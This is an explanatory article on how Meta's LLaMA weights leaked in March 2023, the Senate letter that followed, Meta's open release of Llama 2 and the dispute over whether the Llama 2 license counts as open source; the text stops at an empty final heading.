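# From LLaMA to Llama 2: how Meta moved from restricted to public model weights in 2023

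## How Meta shared LLaMA with researchers and how the weights leaked

LLaMA is a family of large language models, programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced the models on 24 February 2023 and gave them only to researchers who applied. About a week later, an anonymous user put them on a public file-sharing network. That July, Meta released their successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

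### Weights, and what it means to hand them over

A language model is a neural network, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly the parts of the network act on one another. Training adjusts these billions of numbers until the model's predictions are good. After training, the weights more or less are the model, so anyone with the weights file and a short program to load the file can run it. Weights are also called parameters, and their number measures a model's size, so a "7B" model has about 7 billion.

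Most companies with strong models in early 2023 kept the weights private. OpenAI's GPT-3 and ChatGPT ran on OpenAI's machines, and customers used them through a web page or an API, a paid connection that lets a customer's program send text and get text back. Because every exchange went through its machines, OpenAI could filter out violent or sexual content, as The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMA leak* pointed out. It could also quickly close an account or change the model.

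None of that works once someone else has a copy of the model. They can run it offline, without filters or logs. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on a small set of examples to change how it behaves.

An open-weight model has weights that the public can download, regardless of its license. Several, including BLOOM and GPT-NeoX, existed before LLaMA, though none matched the best private models. Meta chose a gated release for LLaMA, a middle course between open and private in which the developer gives the weights only to applicants it has approved.

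### What Meta offered

Meta offered LLaMA in four sizes: 7B, 13B, 33B and 65B (*Introducing LLaMA*, 2023). It trained the two larger models on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and the two smaller ones on 1 trillion.

In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) at Meta trained small models on this many tokens because they cared more about the cost of running the finished model, which recurs every time it produces text, than about the cost of training it. An earlier rule for getting the best model out of a fixed training budget would have limited a 10B model to 200 billion tokens. Their 7B model was still improving after 1 trillion tokens, so they kept training well past the earlier rule's limit.

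The LLaMA paper's best-known result is that LLaMA-13B beat GPT-3, OpenAI's 175B model from 2020, on most benchmarks. On the seven common-sense reasoning tests for which both models have scores, LLaMA-13B won five and narrowly lost two. Its winning margins ranged from wide (78.1 against 60.5 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions) to tiny (79.2 against 78.9 on HellaSwag, where the model picks the likeliest ending to a passage). GPT-3 was nearly three years old by then, and the comparison used the raw model, without the later training that made ChatGPT pleasant to use. Still, LLaMA-13B was about one-thirteenth the size of GPT-3 and could run on a single graphics processor (GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI).

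### The gate, step by step

Meta put the code for running LLaMA on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. Anyone could read the code, but running the model also required the weights. Meta's instructions there, titled *LLaMA*, directed readers to a Google form to request them. Meta decided on requests case by case and intended access for academics, staff of government and civil society organisations, and industry research laboratories. Successful applicants received an email with a signed link, a web address containing a code that authorises the download. They pasted the link into a script that downloaded the files.

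Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement* allowed recipients to use the models only for non-commercial research and prohibited military and surveillance uses. Recipients could not pass the license on to anyone else. Meta could revoke the license at any time, and any breach ended it automatically.

It is less clear how carefully Meta vetted applicants, and both accounts cited here come from outside the company. The Decoder relayed Reddit comments that Meta had asked few questions. In *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), published by Senator Josh Hawley's office, two US senators later complained that the vetting appeared minimal.

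Stricter vetting would have only partly reduced the risk of a leak, because a single approved person could share the weights, and a copy works as well as the original. The files had no built-in check on who was running them. A license can bind the person who accepted it, but it does not stop anyone else from loading the weights. Even a small risk per person adds up across many people. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer approves 1,000 people and each independently has a 1-in-1,000 chance of leaking. The chance of at least one leak is then about 63%.

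### The leak

The first public copy appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board, where a user called "llamanon" posted a torrent in a thread about chatbots. Torrents let people download a large file in pieces from one another's computers, without a central server. The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* and CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* both date the post to Friday 3 March. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* puts it at around 9:45 on Thursday evening, Indian time, which would make it 2 March. The time difference does not explain the discrepancy, since it was also Thursday in the United States then.

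Also on 3 March, someone opened a pull request, a proposed change that a project's owners may accept or ignore, to add the torrent to the official instructions on Meta's GitHub page for LLaMA. It was titled "save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently" and included the link to Meta's application form, seemingly to mock the form. The next day, someone shared links in another pull request to copies on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models.

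That weekend the leaked weights became much faster to download. Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who publishes code under the name shawwn, had started downloading the torrent, which was going to take more than 16 hours. Among the files that had already arrived, Presser found the download link Meta had sent to the leaker. It still worked, and Presser publicized it. Meta disabled the link within about two hours. Presser took about 90 minutes to set up a replacement on a storage service that doesn't charge for downloads. Presser measured a download time of 98 minutes for all four models, the largest of which had taken Meta about 21 days to train on 2,048 GPUs.

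Meta began sending takedown requests on 6 March. Hugging Face removed the copies on its site, and its chief executive, Clement Delangue, warned users against uploading the weights, according to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. In a statement to the press, Meta neither confirmed nor denied the leak outright, but acknowledged that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended "the current release strategy" as a balance between responsibility and openness. By 8 March, Guzman (2023) had reported in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* that Meta would not stop sharing its research.

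The leaked files were genuine. Matthew Di Ferrante, an engineer with access to the official version, compared the two for The Verge and found that they matched.

It is still not known who leaked the weights. The best clue is the link in the torrent. If Meta made a separate link for each approved applicant, as Presser assumed, it could have checked its list to find out whose link this was. Presser doubted that the person was a Meta employee. But the assumption about separate links was an outsider's guess, and even a correct match would identify only the person to whom Meta sent the link. That person might have shared it with a colleague or lost control of an email account. Meta refused to answer The Verge's questions about the leak's origin.

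### Why takedowns could not undo it

Takedown requests work on companies, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, that host files and are willing to remove them. A torrent has no such host, and anyone who has finished downloading it has a complete copy to share.

In Meta's largest recorded takedown effort, a firm acting for the company sent GitHub *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023) on 20 March, a copyright complaint against llama-dl, Presser's download project. GitHub disabled the project and other users' copies of it, 403 repositories in all. But llama-dl was a script for fetching the weights from somewhere else. Removing it made the weights harder to find but didn't affect the copies already on people's disks or the torrent, which Presser had written on the project's page two weeks earlier "isn't going anywhere."

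The takedowns did have some effect on people who wanted to stay within the rules. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told CyberScoop that the model was now in "the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the general public but open to any malicious actor who went looking. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan observed in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The LLaMA is out of the bag* that the leak had also made LLaMA the most capable language model anyone could download.

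### From the data centre to the laptop

The weights are useful only to someone whose computer can hold them. The file size in bytes is the number of parameters times the number of bits per parameter, divided by eight. LLaMA's weights came at 16 bits, or two bytes, each. The sizes below are calculated from the rounded parameter counts in the models' names.

| Model | Exact parameters | Training tokens | Size at 16 bits | Size at 4 bits |
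|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 6.7 billion | 1.0 trillion | 14 GB | 3.5 GB |
| 13B | 13.0 billion | 1.0 trillion | 26 GB | 6.5 GB |
| 33B | 32.5 billion | 1.4 trillion | 66 GB | 16.5 GB |
| 65B | 65.2 billion | 1.4 trillion | 130 GB | 32.5 GB |

The actual file sizes are consistent with this. By exact count, the four models have 117.4 billion parameters in total, which take up 234.8 GB at two bytes each. Presser's download was 235.2 GB, small enough to fit on an ordinary hard drive.

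Running a model is harder than storing it because the weights have to fit in fast memory. At 16 bits per weight, the 65B model was too big for any single GPU of the time, and Meta's instructions split it across eight. Quantization reduces the memory needed by rounding each weight so that it takes fewer bits. At 4 bits, a weight can have only 16 different values, so some precision is lost. In *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* (2023), the programmer Simon Willison wrote that he had not yet seen a solid comparison of how much this reduced the model's quality.

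By 5 March, a hobbyist on the forum Hacker News had the leaked 65B model running at 8 bits per weight, which took about 65 GB, on one 80 GB card rented for $1.50 an hour. Others ran the 7B model on a consumer graphics card that same weekend. Early testers complained that the output was poor, and Presser traced this to Meta's sample code, which picked words too randomly and had no penalty for repetition. With those settings changed, Presser thought the largest model felt close to GPT-3, though this was an impression rather than a measurement.

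On 10 March Georgi Gerganov, a developer in Sofia, released llama.cpp, a program meant to run LLaMA at 4 bits on a MacBook. Meta's original code had required Nvidia GPUs. Gerganov's notes describe the program as "hacked in an evening". In *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, Willison (2023) recounts getting the 7B model working on a laptop that night and the 13B model by the next morning. The 4-bit files came to 4 GB and just under 8 GB, somewhat more than 4 bits per weight would require, because the format also stores scaling factors for the rounded weights. On 12 March someone ran the 7B model on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card, at ten seconds per token. The next day, ten days after the leak, it was running on a phone at 26 seconds per token, too slow for a practical chatbot. In February 2026, when Gerganov's team joined Hugging Face, Willison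 credited llama.cpp with starting the movement to run language models at home.

### Alpaca and other early derivatives

These people were running a raw model. Meta had not fine-tuned LLaMA to answer questions or to refuse harmful ones, so the model continued whatever text it was given. A user who wanted to know about relativity got better results by typing the beginning of an explanation than by asking a question.

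On 13 March, *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), from Stanford University, showed how cheaply this could be changed. The group started with 175 instructions and example answers, all written by people. They gave samples of these to OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 already trained to follow instructions, and had it generate 52,000 more in the same style for less than $500. They then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on the generated examples, which took three hours on eight GPUs and cost less than $100. Five student authors compared Alpaca's answers with text-davinci-003's without knowing which was which. They preferred Alpaca's in 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003's in 89.

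The tie came from one modest set of prompts judged by Alpaca's own developers, who acknowledged that the test was limited. Alpaca made things up more often than the model it copied; for example, it gave the wrong capital for Tanzania. Tatsunori Hashimoto, a faculty member on the project, thought that much of Alpaca's performance came from LLaMA. The $600 covered only the last step of building Alpaca, after Meta had paid for the more expensive work of training LLaMA.

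The Stanford group kept to Meta's terms. They barred commercial use, citing the LLaMA license, OpenAI's ban on using its output to build competitors, and their own lack of adequate safety measures. They published the data and the training recipe but withheld the fine-tuned weights while they asked Meta for guidance. They also set up a public web demo with a content filter and a hidden watermark in its output, but acknowledged that neither safeguard would work once people had weights of their own.

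On 21 March, eight days after the launch, the Stanford researchers took the demo down, blaming hosting costs and "the inadequacies of our content filters". They could do so because they controlled its server. The recipe stayed public, and by 2 April more than 2,400 GitHub users had copied the code, according to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023). One spin-off, Alpaca-LoRA, already had a working demo on Hugging Face.

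The engineer Alfredo Ortega turned the 13B model into a chatbot without a filter on the messaging service Discord. *Runaway LLaMA* recounts that users got it to produce hate speech. Ortega said the chatbot used a legitimately downloaded copy of the model, not a leaked one.

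## The senators' letter and Meta's decision to release Llama 2

On 6 June 2023, three months after the leak, the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company had assessed the risk of releasing LLaMA. The subcommittee's chair, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, signed the letter and asked for answers to nine questions by 15 June. Meta doesn't seem to have answered them publicly. On 18 July, it released Llama 2, a better model, for anyone to download.

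### What the senators wrote

Blumenthal and Hawley accepted much of the case for open models. They wrote that outside researchers could find weaknesses in a downloadable model and run tests that closed systems such as GPT-4 made difficult. They also worried that a few large companies would dominate AI if nobody else had access to strong models.

The senators argued that a company can respond to abuse of a model it keeps on its own machines, whereas LLaMA would "always be available to bad actors". They thought Meta should have foreseen the leak and appeared to have done no "meaningful risk assessment" before the release. They also complained that Meta had done little to stop the model from helping with crimes. In their example, ChatGPT would refuse to write a note from someone pretending to be a person's son and asking for money to get out of trouble, but LLaMA would write it.

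The senators asked for facts that only Meta had, such as how many researchers it had approved and how it had vetted them. They also asked whether Meta had considered offering researchers an API or a sandbox (a restricted environment on Meta's own machines) instead of the weights, and whether there was any level of capability or size at which it would keep a model from the public. Another question was whether Meta had trained LLaMA on posts from Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp.

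### How the charges hold up

Judging by Meta's published documents, the charge about risk assessment is fair. Neither the LLaMA paper nor the model card (a short document describing a model's uses and limits) discusses what would happen if the weights spread beyond approved researchers.

But the senators overstated their case when they wrote that Meta appeared "not to have even considered the ethical implication of its public release". Meta's *LLaMA Model Card* has a section on ethical considerations, which lists misinformation and harmful or biased text among the risks. It also warns against building LLaMA into products without further work on those risks. Meta wrote this advice for researchers who had agreed to its terms, though, and had no plan for anyone else.

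Touvron and colleagues tested LLaMA for toxicity and truthfulness as well as bias, although the senators saw little evidence of testing beyond bias. The researchers had LLaMA complete about 100,000 prompts and used an automatic tool to score the toxicity of the results from 0 to 1. The 65B model averaged 0.128, rising to 0.141 when the prompt asked for a polite and respectful completion. On a test of truthfulness, it gave true answers 57% of the time, against 28% for GPT-3. The LLaMA team acknowledged that such tests were "not sufficient" to understand the risks, and none of them measured whether the model would help with fraud, malware or self-harm, which worried the senators most.

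The senators were right that LLaMA had few built-in refusals. According to its model card, Meta had not trained it with human feedback, so it could produce offensive or false text. The comparison with ChatGPT is uneven, though, because it sets a base model against a finished product.

Two smaller claims in the letter need correcting. The senators wrote that Stanford had taken down Alpaca because of its incorrect and troubling answers, but Stanford also cited rising costs, which were mentioned in the headline of the article the senators cited. They also called Meta's distribution of LLaMA "unrestrained and permissive". That is a good description of what happened to the weights after the leak, but Meta had required approval for access, and its license had barred commercial use.

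In February, Meta had already partly answered the question about users' posts. The LLaMA paper listed the sources of the model's training data, and none was a Meta product. 67% of the data came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and another 15% from C4, a cleaned-up dataset drawn from the same archive. The rest came from GitHub, Wikipedia, two collections of books, scientific papers and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange.

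### Reactions to the letter

Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat on the letter. At a company meeting that week, he reaffirmed Meta's commitment to an "open science-based approach" to AI research. Blumenthal brought up the letter at a hearing on 25 July, a week after Llama 2 came out, and did not mention a reply. According to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he thought the second version had more documentation of its safety work but that business decisions "may have been driving" Meta's agenda.

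Some people in the field saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI in general. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a "nasty gram". He thought lawmakers could discourage open models without passing a law, by pressuring the companies that host them. Vipul Ved Prakash, whose company Together was rebuilding LLaMA's training data for an open project, called the letter a misguided attempt to limit access to a new technology. Christopher Manning, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, wanted rules for large models but did not consider LLaMA's release an unacceptable risk. He thought it was often better to regulate how people use a technology than who can get it.

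Others suspected that OpenAI or its backer, Microsoft, was behind the letter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had testified to the same subcommittee three weeks earlier and agreed with calls for a new AI regulator. William Falcon, who ran the software company Lightning AI, said it almost felt as if OpenAI and Congress were working together. Steven Weber, a professor at Berkeley, thought Microsoft was "running scared" of open models, as it had once been of the free operating system Linux. Neither offered evidence beyond the timing of Altman's testimony and Microsoft's history with Linux, and Microsoft's next move is hard to reconcile with Weber's theory.

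Thierer's worry is more plausible, since a letter from two senators can make a company cautious even without legal force. It did not have that effect on Meta. About a week after the letter, the technology news site The Information reported that Meta was working on a version of LLaMA for commercial use, as VentureBeat noted at the time.

### The release of Llama 2

Meta (2023) announced Llama 2 on 18 July as "free for research and commercial use". Anyone could now get the weights without Meta judging whether they were a suitable researcher, although the license still set some limits.

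Meta released Llama 2 as raw pretrained models, like LLaMA, with 7B, 13B and 70B parameters. It also released a chat version of each, called Llama 2-Chat, which it had fine-tuned to hold conversations and refuse harmful requests. The fine-tuning included reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give more of the kind those people preferred.

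*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta trained the models on 2 trillion tokens, 40% more than it used for the largest LLaMA models. The 70B model scored 68.9 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in many subjects, compared with 63.4 for the largest LLaMA. GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, scored slightly higher at 70.0, and GPT-4 scored 86.4. The 70B model was much weaker than GPT-3.5 at programming, solving 29.9% of the problems in a standard test compared with 48.1%.

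Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced the release on stage at a Microsoft conference. Meta named Microsoft its "preferred partner", but Amazon's cloud service and Hugging Face also offered the models. Microsoft had invested at least $10 billion in OpenAI (Fortune, 2023), but it also rented out computers, so it could earn money from customers who ran either OpenAI's or Meta's models. Llama 2 was free, but cloud companies charged for hosting it, according to Axios' *Meta releases latest AI model for commercial use*.

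Under the partnership, Microsoft applied its own content filter by default when customers ran Llama 2 on Azure, its cloud service. This restored a control that Meta had given up by releasing the weights. Microsoft also promised to optimise the models for Windows so that developers could run them on their own PCs. Developers who did so, or who downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, could leave the filter out.

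### What Meta answered, and what it didn't

Meta published far more about safety with Llama 2 than it had with LLaMA. It did not present this material as a reply to the senators, and much of the work must have started before they wrote, since the Llama 2 team described the chat models as the result of several months of research. The senators' questions are still a useful checklist for reviewing what Meta published.

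| What the senators asked | What Meta published with Llama 2 | What stayed unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| How many researchers did Meta approve, and how did it vet them? | It had received more than 100,000 requests for the first model | The number approved and the criteria |
| Did it assess the risk of a leak? | No account of an assessment | The whole question |
| What did it do in training to prevent abuse? | Safety training and adversarial testing of the chat models | Why the raw models had no such training |
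| Did it consider an API or a sandbox? | Hosted versions, offered alongside the download | Why researchers needed the full weights |
| When would it withhold a model? | It held back a 34B model for lack of testing time | Any general rule |
| Did it train on its users' posts? | For Llama 2, no data from Meta's products or services | The names of the sources it did use |

The 100,000 requests reflect the demand for LLaMA, but we can't infer from them how many people received it. They also suggest how hard it would have been to prevent leaks while granting access at that scale. If Meta had approved only a tenth of the applicants, and each had a 1-in-1,000 chance of leaking the weights, as in the earlier illustration, at least one leak would have been almost certain.

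Most of the new safety evidence comes from red-teaming, in which Meta's staff and outside firms tried to make the models misbehave so that developers could fix the problems they found. In a separate evaluation, human raters judged the chat models' answers to about 2,000 adversarial prompts, and Llama 2-Chat generally did better than other open models. The Llama 2 team warned that the content standards behind these ratings probably favoured its own models, and that it had tested only in English. On ToxiGen, an automatic test for toxic text, the chat models produced toxic answers at most 0.01% of the time, according to a copy of Meta's model card hosted by Mintlify. Meta had used a different toxicity test for LLaMA, so the scores can't be used to measure improvement.

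These results also cover only the chat models. Meta released the raw models too, so someone who wanted the fake note from a son could download a version without safety training. Meta left much of the remaining work to developers building products. Its *Responsible Use Guide* for them covers choosing a use, setting content policies, preparing data and fine-tuning the model.

Meta came closest to answering the question of when it would withhold a model when it delayed the 34B version of Llama 2. Touvron and colleagues attributed the delay to "a lack of time to sufficiently red team". They still released the 70B model, which was twice as large and scored higher on nearly every benchmark, so Meta evidently held the 34B model back because it was unfinished rather than too capable.

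Meta disclosed less about Llama 2's training data than it had about LLaMA's. The LLaMA paper had named each source and its share, but the Llama 2 team described only "a new mix of data from publicly available sources" that excluded data from Meta's own products and from some sites with a lot of personal information. In *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama*, Goldman (2024) nevertheless writes that Llama 2's training data included Facebook and Instagram material. She gives no source, and the Llama 2 paper's direct statement is better evidence. Her claim does fit Llama 4, a later model that Meta trained using data from its products and services, according to Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*.

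### Why Meta changed course

One explanation is that Meta was already in the habit of sharing its research openly, so it didn't really change its mind. In 2013, when Yann LeCun was discussing whether to lead Facebook's new AI laboratory, FAIR, he first asked whether it would open-source its work. According to Goldman, Zuckerberg told him not to worry, since the company already did this with its software. In November 2022, FAIR released Galactica, a language model trained on scientific texts, with open weights. Galactica cited papers that didn't exist and described the benefits of eating crushed glass, and Meta's researchers shut down the public demo after three days of criticism.

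LeCun blamed that episode for the restrictions on LLaMA. The last time Meta had made a language model available to everyone, he wrote on X, "people threw vitriol at our face". If he was right, the restrictions were an exception to Meta's usual practice, and Llama 2 was a return to it. The LLaMA paper supports this, because it shows that Meta had chosen training data "compatible with open-sourcing" before the model leaked.

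Habit doesn't fully explain the decision. FAIR had built LLaMA, but Llama 2 came from Meta's generative AI group, which Zuckerberg had set up after LLaMA's release to get the technology into Meta's products quickly. Meta's executives also disagreed about openness. The New York Times (2023) reported that Meta's chief legal officer, Jennifer Newstead, had warned Zuckerberg that open-sourcing AI could attract the attention of regulators who were already pursuing the company. Other executives asked how Meta could charge for something its customers were used to getting for free.

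A second explanation is that the leak had made restricting access pointless, but that was as good a reason to keep the next model private as to publish it. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Goldman that the attempt to keep LLaMA restricted "felt a bit like Swiss cheese". The leak released only the first model, so Meta could still have kept Llama 2 on its own servers and sold access to it, as OpenAI did with its models, or offered researchers the sandbox that the senators suggested.

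The leak seems to have mattered more because it revealed demand for the model. LeCun recalled that he and other leaders were surprised by how many developers wanted it. Messages urging Meta to open-source it reached Zuckerberg, LeCun and the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, and led to weekly calls about what to do with the next version. After Galactica, Meta had reason to expect that an open release would bring mostly abuse. LLaMA brought criticism too, but thousands of people also built on Meta's work. LeCun told this story in 2024, after Llama had succeeded and his side had won the argument, so he may have made the case for release sound more obvious than it was. The New York Times places the lawyers' warnings before a meeting in late January 2023. If that order is right, the argument over openness was under way before LLaMA came out.

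Zuckerberg had made a business case for sharing Meta's AI tools on the company's earnings call of 26 April 2023, almost six weeks before the senators' letter. He told investors that Meta, unlike some of its competitors, did not sell cloud computing and so had less reason to keep its tools to itself. He argued that Meta would do better if the industry standardised on the tools Meta used, because the company would then benefit from other people's improvements. In June he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that LLaMA, or the model underlying it, would power AI agents that businesses and creators could use in Meta's apps. In the July announcement, Meta made a similar argument for openness, citing PyTorch, its free software for building AI, which had become an industry standard.

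There is less direct evidence that Meta wanted to make its rivals' products cheap. Patrick Wendell of Databricks, a company that offers Llama to its customers, told Goldman that Zuckerberg was "commoditizing the market" so that one or two companies could not control access to AI. Wendell was an outsider giving his interpretation more than a year later. Zuckerberg came close to saying this himself in July 2024, when he wrote that releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue as it would for companies that sold access to their models. One can reasonably infer that he also saw the harm to those companies as an advantage, but the statements from 2023 are about setting a standard.

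The business case also explains why Meta allowed commercial use, which the other two explanations do not. Meta could have kept up its research tradition, or dropped unworkable access controls, by releasing the weights for non-commercial use only. But to make Llama a standard, it had to let companies build products with it.

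## What the Llama 2 license allowed and why its "open source" label was disputed

In its July 2023 announcement, Meta called Llama 2 the next generation of its "open source" language model. Since 1998, programmers had used that term for software that anyone may use, change and pass on for any purpose. Later in July, the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the Open Source Definition and approves licenses under it, asked Meta to correct itself. The OSI has no trademark on the phrase, so it could not force Meta to stop using it.

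### The license, clause by clause

Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023) begins by granting anyone who accepts it the right to use, copy, modify and distribute the model worldwide without paying Meta. Meta dropped the first LLaMA license's bans on commercial use and redistribution. Licensees also own the changes they make, so a company can fine-tune Llama 2 on its own documents and sell the result.

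Anyone who passes the model on has to include a copy of the agreement and keep a one-line copyright notice in a text file. Most open-source licenses have a similar condition.

A less ordinary restriction bars licensees from using Llama 2 or its output to improve any large language model except Llama 2 and its derivatives. Stanford had built Alpaca by training LLaMA on answers from an OpenAI model. A developer could do the same with Llama 2's answers only if the model being trained was another version of Llama 2. Read literally, the ban also covers using Llama 2 to sort or label another model's training data. It would have been hard to enforce, since text doesn't usually show which model produced it, and someone who finds the text online has never agreed to Meta's terms.

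The license also binds users to a separate acceptable use policy, which forbids uses such as operating critical infrastructure and work involving controlled substances. Under Meta's *Acceptable Use Policy* for Llama 3, users promise not to break the law with the model or "allow others to" do so. The Llama 2 license links to the policy instead of reproducing it, and has no rule for what happens if Meta edits the page.

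If a user broke the license's terms, Meta could end the license, and the user then had to delete the model. This was safer for users than the first LLaMA license, which Meta could revoke at any time. But a licensee who sued anyone, claiming that Llama 2 or its output infringed the licensee's intellectual property, would lose the license on the day of filing. A newspaper that used Llama 2 and sued Meta for training it on the newspaper's articles would have had to stop using it. Licensees also had to cover Meta's losses if someone else sued over their use of the model, and Meta gave no warranty that the model worked.

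### The 700-million-user threshold

The license's best-known restriction is in Section 2. A company needs Meta's permission to use Llama 2 if its products had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before the model's release. Meta can refuse for any reason, and until it agrees, the company has no rights under the license, even for research. The count covers all products of the company and its affiliates, whether or not they use Llama 2.

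A firm needs Meta's permission to use Llama 2 if it had more than 700 million users in June 2023, the month before the model's release on 18 July. A firm that was below that threshold in June doesn't need permission, even if it later grows past 700 million.

But each new version of Llama has its own release date. IntuitionLabs' *Open-Weight AI Model Licenses* (2026), a technology company's comparison of license terms, notes that the Llama 4 license of April 2025 applies the same test to the month before that release. A firm that grew past the user limit between the two releases could therefore keep using Llama 2 but would need Meta's permission to use Llama 4.

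| Firm | Users in June 2023 | Users in March 2025 | Llama 2 | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already large | 750 million | 750 million | Needs permission | Needs permission |
| Growing | 50 million | 720 million | No permission needed | Needs permission |
| Shrinking | 750 million | 300 million | Needs permission | No permission needed |

The threshold in Section 2 does not apply to anyone who receives Llama 2 inside a finished product from another licensee. The large firm in the table could buy a customer-service program built on Llama 2 without asking Meta, but it could not download the weights and build its own.

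Very few companies had 700 million users, and they included some of Meta's main competitors, such as Google. The clause kept them from getting Meta's work for free while affecting almost no one else. That fits Zuckerberg's plan to make Meta's tools an industry standard.

### The Open Source Initiative's objection

The Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* relies on two points of the Open Source Definition. Point 5 forbids discrimination against persons or groups, which the OSI thought the 700-million-user threshold violated. Point 6 forbids restricting what people use the software for, as the acceptable use policy did. In the OSI's view, Meta had confused open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions".

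The OSI objected to Meta calling Llama 2 open source, not to its wish to protect itself from competitors. Stephen O'Grady, a co-founder of the analyst firm RedMonk, explained the problem to The Register in *Meta's Llama 2 is not open source* (2023): "Imagine if Linux was open source unless you worked at Facebook." Karen Sandler, a lawyer who runs the Software Freedom Conservancy, also concluded that the user threshold alone disqualified the license from being open source.

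The OSI's objection to forbidding harmful uses is less obvious. It argues that nobody can know in advance what a technology will be good for. The kernel, or core, of Linux ended up in medical devices, aeroplanes and rockets, which its developers could not have listed in a license. A ban on work with controlled substances could hinder useful medical research, and a ban on use in critical infrastructure could stop an engineer from making a power grid safer.

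The OSI even objected to the requirement that users obey the law. Laws differ between countries, and some are unjust. A dissident who used the model to write a banned pamphlet would break the license as well as the law, and could lose the right to use the model anywhere. Open-source developers don't want criminals to use their software either, but they leave punishing crimes to courts and legislatures.

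This is a good argument against putting such rules in a license, but it doesn't show that the rules do more harm than good for a language model. Unlike a kernel, which is one component among many, a chatbot can write a scam email with no further engineering. The OSI also defends the freedom to use a tool without weighing it against the harm that a particular tool might do.

The OSI did not mention the ban on improving other language models, although it breaches point 6 at least as clearly as the use policy does, because it closes the field of AI development to anyone who wants to work on a rival model. The ban also affected far more developers than the 700-million threshold did.

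### The case for Meta

Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's AI laboratory FAIR, acknowledged limits to the company's openness in an October 2023 interview with The Verge. She said that Meta had to balance the benefits of sharing against the costs to its business, and that existing licenses weren't designed for systems trained on huge amounts of outside data.

The second point has some merit. Programmers write and edit the source code of an ordinary program, and anyone who has it can see how the program works. No one writes a model's weights by hand, and reading them explains very little. It is unclear whether the "source" of a model is the weights, the training code, the training data or all of these. The Open Source Initiative acknowledged that it was unclear whether "open source" could apply to a language model at all, and had begun holding events to work out a definition.

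But this uncertainty is about what a developer must publish, while the OSI objected to the limits on who could use Llama 2 and for what. A license that shuts out the largest companies discriminates against them whether it covers software or a model. If the old definition didn't fit models, Meta also had a reason to use another term.

A more practical defence is that the release was valuable whatever Meta called it. The OSI welcomed Meta's "lowering barriers" to powerful AI. A start-up could download Llama 2, change it and sell products built on it, which no license for GPT-4 allowed. For such a company, the license differed in practice from an open-source one mainly in its ban on using Llama 2 to train other models, and in its list of forbidden uses if the company's work came near one of them.

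The OSI was right about the label, and this defence doesn't really contradict it. People can welcome Meta's release of the model and still think that companies should not have to check an "open source" model's license for exceptions.

### A definition for AI, and the later complaints

In October 2024, the OSI published its Open Source AI Definition, which requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must also publish the weights, the code, and enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer does not always have to publish the data itself, and some open-source advocates thought this compromise was too weak.

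Llama 2 does not meet this definition because its license restricts use and because Meta disclosed too little about the training data for anyone to rebuild the model. Meta told The Verge that it disagreed with the new definition and that there was no single definition of open source AI.

In January 2025, the Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for users' freedom to run and change software, judged the license for Llama 3.1, a model Meta had released the previous July. Slashdot's *FSF* quotes the foundation's advice not to use the license or any software released under it. The foundation objected that Meta, through its use policy, was taking on powers that governments should exercise "only" through democratic lawmaking. Slashdot's own summary still called Llama 3.1 "a powerful open-source AI model".

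The Open Source Initiative (OSI) repeated its objection in 2025 in *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*. It agreed with the foundation and accused Meta of "open washing", or using the good reputation of open source to promote something else. It added that the new AI definition wasn't needed to reach this conclusion, since the Llama licenses already failed the old one.

The OSI was less careful in its second complaint, writing that all the restrictions from earlier licenses remained when Meta had loosened the one on training other models. IntuitionLabs points out that from Llama 3.1 onward, developers could train other models on Llama's output if they put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name. They also had to display "Built with Llama" on a website or in their documentation, which the Llama 2 license had not required.

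The OSI's further claim that newer licenses excluded anyone in the European Union from using the model was too broad. In the Llama 4 policy, Meta withholds rights to multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people who live in the EU and companies based mainly there. They may still use another company's product that contains such a model. Meta says an EU resident who works for a company based elsewhere may use the models at work, but not for personal projects.

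This distinction helped little with Llama 4, because Meta built all the released models to handle images. A company in Berlin could use a chatbot that an American firm had made with Llama 4, but it had no license to make its own. This restriction discriminates by place of residence, which point 5 of the OSD rules out at least as clearly as discrimination by size.

### What the label is worth in EU law

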